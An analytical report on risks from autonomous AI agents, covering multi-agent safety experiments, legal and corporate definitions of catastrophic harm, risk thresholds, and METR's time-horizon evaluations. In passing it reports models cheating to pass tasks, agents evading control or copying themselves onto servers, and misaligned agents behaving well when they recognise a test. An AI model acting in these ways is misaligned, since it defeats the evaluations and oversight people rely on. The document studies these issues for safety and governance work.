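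Shared weaknesses matter more for accidents and misalignment. If a thousand employees each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of having a dangerous fault, on average one has it and the other 999 can notice and respond. With a thousand copies of one model, there is a 99.9% chance that none has the fault and a 0.1% chance that all do. The expected number is the same, but if the copies have the fault, none is left without it to notice and respond. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents sharing a model or tools could fail in this correlated way. They add that evidence from deployed systems is limited, so this premise rests more on reasoning than on experience.

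Copying lets a developer who finds a fault correct every copy at once. But experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that copies do not automatically check each other's work. In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of nine agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts, and eight programmers wrote one part each. All nine ran on the same model.

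The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the task so that no program could do both, and the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. That is 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the two other models.

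In a second task, agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on a different task, would not have predicted these results.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own parts and were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients and, if they did discover this, to try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models and shrank to 4 after adjusting for these three behaviours, which statistically explain 84% of it. For the news task, this explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

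The 84% figure may be too high, because the Claude model that labelled the behaviours from the agents' writing knew how each program had scored. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the score may still have influenced what it looked for. The study also covers only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a conflict between safety and cost. Still, it is good evidence that sound individual agents can make an unsafe team, because no agent was given a bad goal. Staying within an assigned task is usually desirable, and an agent that rewrites other people's work on its own initiative can cause other problems.

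### Whether safeguards can keep up

The argument's conclusion is conditional, and the same experiments give some reason to think that people can meet the condition. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The gap closed when the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one programmer was both responsible for the system's safety and authorized to change any part of it. On the news task, the same combination brought most models to within a few points of a single agent. These measures took little effort, but someone had to know about the problem before using them.

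Safeguards against misaligned agents are less developed. The United Nations panel warned in its July report, as quoted by Rudaw, that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". A company can limit an agent's access, but Bengio and colleagues note that competition may push companies to relax limits that are costly or slow to build.

Customers' caution may slow this trend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of AI safety researchers, describes doubts about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. Those doubts have not stopped the trend, since the paper also reports that agent releases accelerated sharply in 2025 while agents became more autonomous.

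Autonomy makes some kinds of harm easier to cause, but it can also reduce harm, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm overall. A defender's agent may close a security hole overnight that would have stayed open until morning if the agent had to wait for approval. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity.

People who accept most of the premises still disagree about what to do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues for always keeping some human control. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect institutions to adapt to agents gradually. The safeguards an agent needs depend on how bad the outcome could be. A hospital can tolerate an agent that occasionally deletes recoverable files, but a small chance of thousands of deaths would call for much stronger protection, even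 if the agent were no more autonomous.

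## How much harm counts as severe, and how likely it must be

Risk combines the size of a harm with the chance that it will happen. Developers and lawmakers have written a good deal about size, sometimes with exact figures, but have been much vaguer about chance, partly because nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

### The definitions compared

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work also covers smaller harms.

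The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for Californian and European rules, has a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the Preparedness Framework's "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, its financial threshold is at least 200 times higher. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, because the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks and the Frontier Governance Framework meets legal requirements. That is a fair reason, but readers who see "severe harm" in an OpenAI document have to check which framework it refers to.

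The lower figures come from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
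- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California has therefore made autonomy part of the definition. An agent's theft of $2 billion can count if nobody supervises it, but the clause on unsupervised conduct doesn't apply if a criminal closely directs the agent, even though the victims lose just as much. The word "meaningful" would be hard to apply to a user who approves a coding agent's every step without reading it.

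Lawmakers narrowed the definition further before passing the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the exemptions include lawful activity of the federal government and information already publicly available in substantially the same form. Losses in the value of equity don't count either, so an agent's mistake that cut a company's market value by $20 billion but destroyed nothing would fall outside the definition.

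New York has adopted the same definition in the RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act replaced an earlier term with "catastrophic risk" and specified harm from a single incident. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

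Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no general figure for how much harm that is. It says it uses the term in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it, and it addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is more specific and concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

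Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers outcomes with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, again without figures. Meta then lists specific outcomes, such as a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". For loss of control, many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, so Meta counts the failure of a control mechanism as the catastrophic outcome, such as losing the ability to monitor an AI system while it operates. Meta therefore doesn't have to estimate deaths or dollars, but it has to assume that catastrophe would eventually follow.

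The European Union's code of practice takes the term "systemic risk" from the EU's AI Act. The term means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the code's four high-risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

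| Source | Deaths or injuries | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No single-incident rule |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Single incident, though the definition is not limited to these figures |
| Anthropic | No general figure | No figure | Existential threats or destabilized global systems |
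| Meta | No figure | No figure | Large-scale, devastating, potentially irreversible |
| California Legislature, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Single incident, with one of three kinds of conduct |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Wide effect on the market, health, safety, rights or society |

The thresholds also differ in their ratio of financial damage to people harmed. California's $1 billion and 50 people give a ratio of $20 million per person, while OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of people give roughly $100 million. Probably nobody intended these ratios, but a higher one makes it harder for a purely financial disaster to qualify. This matters because much of the damage an agent could do entirely by computer would be financial.

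### What OpenAI's five criteria exclude

OpenAI makes a danger a Tracked Category only if it is severe and also plausible, measurable, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these criteria partly on an earlier Meta framework.

OpenAI requires a danger to have a plausible causal path, so it leaves out the bare possibility that a very capable agent will do something terrible that nobody has thought of. This requirement is sensible because developers can't test for a danger they can't describe, but it means a real danger could go unassessed. Meta has the same criterion and concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

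Requiring a danger to be "measurable" excludes dangers that don't have good tests yet, even if they are as large and as likely as the ones that can be measured. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it requires a scenario that it can simulate, which has a similar effect.

The "severe" criterion excludes anything that could not reach OpenAI's higher threshold. A cyberattack that closed a region's hospitals for a week and led to thirty deaths would not count as severe under this criterion.

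"Net new" means new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed. An outcome can qualify because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who causes it, so the criterion is much broader than it sounds. For example, a novice's ability to make a biological weapon would be new, even though states have made such weapons before. The criterion excludes harms that AI makes no easier, cheaper or more common.

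A fixed date also keeps the comparison from drifting. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, every increase might look small while the total grew. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) calls a similar practice a slippery slope when companies apply it to models with publicly downloadable weights. No one can recall such a model after its release.

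The last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", excludes damage that builds slowly and that institutions could still correct, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. This criterion is harder to apply to agents. An agent that copies itself onto rented servers may cause no immediate harm, so it meets the criterion only if people could not remove it later. Meta, which uses the same test, says gradual harms are still serious and are handled through its other processes.

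### Two invented cases

Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a payments company one night and moves $3 billion to accounts from which the company cannot recover it. In a separate case, unsupervised copies of one agent spend a year defrauding 200 unconnected companies of $50 million each, or $10 billion in all.

| Definition | One theft of $3 billion | 200 frauds of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
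| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Too small | Too small, even added together |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Anthropic | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Meta | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| California and New York | Counts | Doesn't count if each fraud is its own incident |
| EU code of practice | A matter of judgement | A matter of judgement, with a better case for wide spread |

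The two state laws give the oddest result. They count the smaller loss but not the one more than three times as large, because each fraud in the larger total reaches only a twentieth of the billion-dollar threshold. A regulator might argue that a year-long campaign by copies of one agent is a single incident, but California's definition has no rule for adding losses together.

Gomez and colleagues identify this as a general weakness. They designed a scheme for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. In one, the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image scored as a moderate harm, and the scheme flagged the case only because it grouped incidents with a common cause. The EU already requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root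 cause. Under such a rule, the 200 frauds would probably count as one $10 billion event.

The single-incident rule has some merit, because people misuse any popular product often enough for the losses to add up. If a law counted all those losses together, even email would qualify as catastrophic. But combining only losses with a shared cause would avoid most of that problem. It would also suit agents well, since copies of one model can share a fault or be used by the same criminal.

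Whether California's definition covers the payments company's loss depends on how the loss happened. If the agent lost the same $3 billion by mistakenly sending duplicate payments that nobody could reverse, the loss would probably fall outside the definition, because the agent would not have committed theft or a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control. A company that assessed only the risks in SB 53 could therefore overlook the largest accidents.

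Neither case comes close to the $200 billion bar for severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the bar applies to the harm an ability could lead to, and an agent that can empty one well-defended payments company might be able to empty others. Sixty-seven such thefts would reach $200 billion. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, so the agents in both cases might cross it even though the losses are too small to count as severe harm.

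Where a definition gives no figure, the developer decides what counts as severe. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that a $3 billion theft is a crime and not a destabilization of global systems. If the payments company's collapse stopped trade across a continent, it could reasonably conclude the opposite. Meta's list of outcomes is more specific and includes "significant financial loss" through scaled fraud. That describes the 200 frauds well, but Meta does not specify how much loss is significant. This flexibility lets a company consider circumstances that no figure would capture, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company judged wrongly.

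### Limits on probability

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits the probability of a harm of a given size. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example that an AI system must not raise by more than Y percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of damage.

Other industries have set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate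 to the benefit.

These numbers can look more objective than they are. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British regulators of dangerous-goods transport treat a chance above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. Swiss regulators set that limit at 1 in 1 billion for tunnels and fixed installations, which is 100,000 times stricter.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an agent helps someone carry out a particular mass-casualty attack, and analysts estimate that ten groups a year would use the agent to try. Each group's chance of success can then be at most about 1 in 100,000, so the capability threshold is set at the level of ability that would raise it above that. The developer tests each model for that ability instead of estimating the whole risk again.

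The example also shows why the permitted chance of success is hard to set. With a hundred groups, it would be ten times smaller, and an AI company has little idea how many groups there are. Intelligence agencies may know more about that, but they know less than the company about what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that risk estimates should inform decisions, but not determine them until the estimates improve.

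Even an unreliable risk threshold would have some advantages. A company that has written down an acceptable chance of severe harm in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and notice if it is stricter about one. But the company would have a new reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty would make that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators verify the estimates, or having separate assessors estimate each step on the path to harm.

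Raman and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty with more caution. They recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with a margin of safety. They think a developer should act when a model substantially increases risk, without waiting for a severe increase. A developer that plans to release the weights publicly might set the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert. When the range of uncertainty around a test result overlaps the threshold, the developer should collect more data before treating the model as safe.

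The two papers also differ over benefits. Koessler and colleagues would allow a looser limit for a technology with greater benefits, as regulators do elsewhere. Raman and colleagues treat the limits on intolerable risks as absolute and would weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk. Their list of intolerable risks is also broader, and includes severe harm to human rights and equality as well as small harms that compound. This breadth makes absolute limits difficult to apply, because people disagree much more about what counts as severe inequality than about what counts as mass death.

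Both papers leave the numbers to others. For example, a sample threshold from Raman and colleagues is AI research that speeds up machine-learning development by "y%", with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control. Both papers also argue that governments should help choose these numbers, since the public bears most of the risk.

The companies haven't set a probability threshold for severe harm either. Anthropic promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it, but its policy sets no probability above which it must stop. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", but gives no figure. Meta publishes numerical criteria, but they apply to test results. For example, a model should respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a set about biological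 weapons. California's lawmakers gave figures for deaths and dollar damage but described the required probability only as "foreseeable and material".

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the available estimates are mostly expert opinion. For the largest recent set, published in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, every expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they considered each level over the next five years.

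On MIT FutureTech's scale, a "substantial" harm means up to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and a "severe" one means up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion. The $3 billion theft would be severe, and each $50 million fraud would be substantial. A loss of $40 billion has no level because the scale skips from $10 billion to $100 billion. The catastrophic level implies a value of $100,000 per death, compared with California's $20 million.

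If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The average was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes cyberattack, self-replication and AI development, and 21.0% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the dangers, the average estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

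These figures are difficult to take literally. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The risks overlap, which lowers that chance, but not below the 21.5% for the most likely risk. The experts may also have had very different events in mind, since the catastrophic level includes authoritarian lock-in and a global loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues caution that the results summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that a small change to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

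A rough estimate of probability can still be useful if it is far enough from the limit. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. If the experts were a hundred times too pessimistic, the annual chance would still be nearly five times the 1 in 10,000 that British regulators consider unacceptable for a transport accident with 1,000 deaths. The comparison is loose, because the survey counts harms other than deaths, but it suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ignore probability. A developer can't use the survey to estimate its own share of the risk, because the experts were judging AI as a whole.

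### Why companies mostly limit capabilities instead

A developer might hope to learn its own share by testing its agents. Suppose it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that they cause a catastrophe, and people run a million agent sessions a day. That makes 365 million sessions a year. If each carries the same small chance, the most that the developer can allow per session is

0.0001 ÷ 365,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000000027,

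or about 3 in 10 trillion.

Testers now run the agent 10,000 times and see nothing catastrophic. If the true chance of catastrophe per run is *p*, the probability of getting 10,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below that, which is still about a billion times the limit. To show by testing alone that the rate is below the limit, they would need about 11 trillion clean runs, as many sessions as users would run in 30,000 years.

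The developer can reduce the gap, because most sessions could never cause a catastrophe. An agent that can only edit a spreadsheet, for example, can't shut down a power grid. If one session in a million gives an agent dangerous access, only 365 sessions a year matter, and each can carry a chance of catastrophe of up to about 3 in 10 million without exceeding the limit. Ten thousand clean tests of that kind of session would still be about a thousand times too weak, compared with a billion times too weak if every session counted. Restricting access therefore reduces both the danger and the evidence a developer needs.

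Safeguards can reduce the gap further. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, all three will miss only one in a billion. Aircraft engineers similarly combine the failure rates of separate parts, because nobody can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before approving it. But the calculation fails if the checks are not independent, as when an AI reviewer runs on the same model as the agent. A misaligned agent might also behave well because it recognises a test, and then even trillions of clean runs would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

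A capability threshold avoids most of this arithmetic. If a model cannot break into a payments company, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would try across its 365 million sessions. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but they recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

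This works only while testers can show that the model lacks the ability. Once a model has the dangerous ability, as OpenAI concluded about Astra's cyber abilities in September 2026, the developer again has to judge how often its safeguards might fail and what failure rate is too high.

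## How an agent's autonomy is measured and a threshold judged crossed

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer needs tasks that the model fails and a measure of how hard those tasks are. Ordinary test scores don't provide that measure, because 70% on one set of questions and 40% on another aren't on a common scale. In a widely cited approach, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate.

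### How METR works out a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Each agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the professionals, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

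METR next fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to predict an agent's chance of success at a task from how long the task takes a person. Suppose an agent repeatedly attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, for a total of 60 runs per length.

| Time a person needs | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 57 | 95% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 46 | 77% | 80% |
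| 4 hours | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The fitted curve is *P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/4), where *t* is the human time in hours. It falls to 80% at one hour and 50% at four hours, which are the agent's 80% and 50% time horizons. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

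The distance between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that each additional minute of task length carries the same chance of failure, as in radioactive decay. In that case the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Which figure matters depends on how many failures the agent's user can tolerate.

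At the task length that marks its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

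The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, not the agent. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may never have worked for eight hours.

### From two hours to a working week

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They put it at around 110 minutes for the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if this trend continued and carried over to real work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

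Growth has since been faster. By January 2026, nine months after the paper, horizons had increased about sixfold, according to METR (2026), which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. METR published its latest update on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people much longer than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

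| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Even specialists have found this growth hard to predict. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought that forecast was much too conservative.

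The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. There are few very long tasks, and when METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The rest were estimates. The figures also depend on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

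An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much such problems affect the results by varying the treatment of the human times. One variation counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time might be wrong as well.

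Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can hide uneven progress in what models have learned to do.

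### When models outgrow the tasks

A task set is saturated when the best models complete so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. For a time horizon, this means that the curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there are no data. Suppose an agent completes 60% of 16-hour tasks and METR has nothing longer. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the agent's horizon is 24 hours. If the odds halve only when the length quadruples, it is 36 hours. If the agent completes 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the two horizons become 37 and 87 hours. A 10-point rise in the success rate, combined with a flatter curve, therefore more than triples the estimate, from 24 to 87 hours.

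METR acknowledged the problem in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model's result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated by getting a passing score without properly doing the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. R&D World reported that discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

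Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of labor. In a forum exchange titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter estimated that even the incomplete human timings in METR's earlier sets took several researcher-years, and expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. METR's November update includes longer tasks, though Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. The update therefore adds data to a part of the curve that had none, but with less certainty about where each task belongs on the scale.

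### Why a long horizon is not a measure of danger

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, whom it likens to a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project. It has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can do a week's programming may therefore be poor at a much shorter task of another kind, such as deceiving a bank's staff for an afternoon.

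A large harm can also consist of many short tasks. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people, or many copies of an agent, could do them in parallel. A fraud campaign against hundreds of companies might be divisible in the same way, so an agent with a horizon of an hour or two could perhaps carry one out. The horizon also measures only an agent's ability, not its permissions, access or aims.

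Task length can still be a useful trigger for closer scrutiny. Anthropic formerly used software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a checkpoint for autonomy. Such a checkpoint doesn't have to measure harm, provided that models reach it well before they become dangerous and testers can tell when that happens. Its weakness was that models passed it quickly. The longest time horizons rose from just over two hours to about 12 between August 2025 and February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was also so wide that the model could still have been within the two-to-eight-hour range.

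### What goes into a verdict

Assessors can't test a catastrophe directly, so they use proxy tests, which stand in for part of the route to harm. For an attack on a power grid, the proxy might be a break-in to a simulated network. For AI research, METR uses two tasks. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. In Sunlight, the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Assessors then have to judge how well success on the proxy predicts success at the real task.

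The next step is elicitation, which METR keeps separate from measurement. It first tries the model on a small development set, where it picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as a badly formatted request. It then runs the model on the larger test set, because if it tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the result might reflect the tuning. Afterwards it checks whether the model ran out of tokens and whether any success came from cheating. Automatic searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is a long time for a company about to release a product.

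Margins of safety, such as Google's alert thresholds, allow for what the tests miss. When abilities grow exponentially, a margin can also be expressed as time. If the threshold were a horizon of 160 hours and the alert were set at 40, the gap would be two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate. If the measured horizon were too low by a factor of two, which is well within the error bars of recent results, half of that time would already have passed when the alert was triggered.

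The remaining evidence is less formal. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests, run over ten business days of access, were supplementary. Relying on Anthropic is defensible because a company's staff see how a model performs over months of real work, which no outside test can reproduce in two weeks. But it makes METR's conclusions depend on what Anthropic chooses to share and how frankly its staff answer.

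Staff surveys are also limited because people are reporting on themselves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but cautioned that there were reasons to doubt numbers that large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combines its researchers' views with less subjective records of how much they use agents, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. Those records are harder to exaggerate, but changing more code doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are making more progress.

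Outside assessors reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, although METR (2026) wrote the first draft and signed off on the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had much deeper access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers largely have to take its reasons on trust.

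### Ruling in, ruling out, and doing neither

An assessor can rule a capability in, with evidence that the model has it, or rule it out, with evidence that the model lacks it. Easy tests are good for ruling capabilities out. If an agent cannot break into a simulated office network with no defenders, it almost certainly cannot break into a defended power grid. If it does break into the office network, the assessor can no longer use this test to rule out an attack on the grid, but has little evidence that the agent could break into the grid, and so needs a harder test.

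For several years, easy tests were enough because models failed them, until they began passing nearly all of them. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model completed some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not establish an upper bound from testing alone without building more hard tasks.

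METR still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task, and the results fitted the existing trend. It said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The judgement is sensible, but it gives weaker assurance than a test the model fails, because it rests on a few observed mistakes and on the assumption that the model has not jumped ahead of the trend.

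Much therefore depends on what a developer does when it can neither rule a capability in nor rule it out. If it treats a threshold as crossed until the capability is ruled out, saturation pushes it towards stronger safeguards, sometimes for models that turn out not to need them. If it waits for the capability to be ruled in, saturation removes the warning and leaves safeguards unchanged. OpenAI followed the more cautious rule with Astra's cyber abilities, so for a few weeks in August 2026 it treated the threshold as crossed because it lacked the evidence to rule that out.

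The cautious rule, which treats a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out, is better for severe harm because missing safeguards can do much more harm than unnecessary ones. But it cannot work indefinitely. If developers cannot rule out any threshold for any new model, the thresholds no longer distinguish one model from another, and a developer has to argue that its safeguards make the model safe.

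### Weak elicitation

Critics often complained that METR tested models with its own scaffolds, which were worse than the commercial coding agents people use. So METR tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on its tasks and, according to the forum exchange, found no significant difference. That is reassuring for software, where METR has years of practice, but less so for newer kinds of task or for an attacker who can use far more computing time per attempt than a tester allows.

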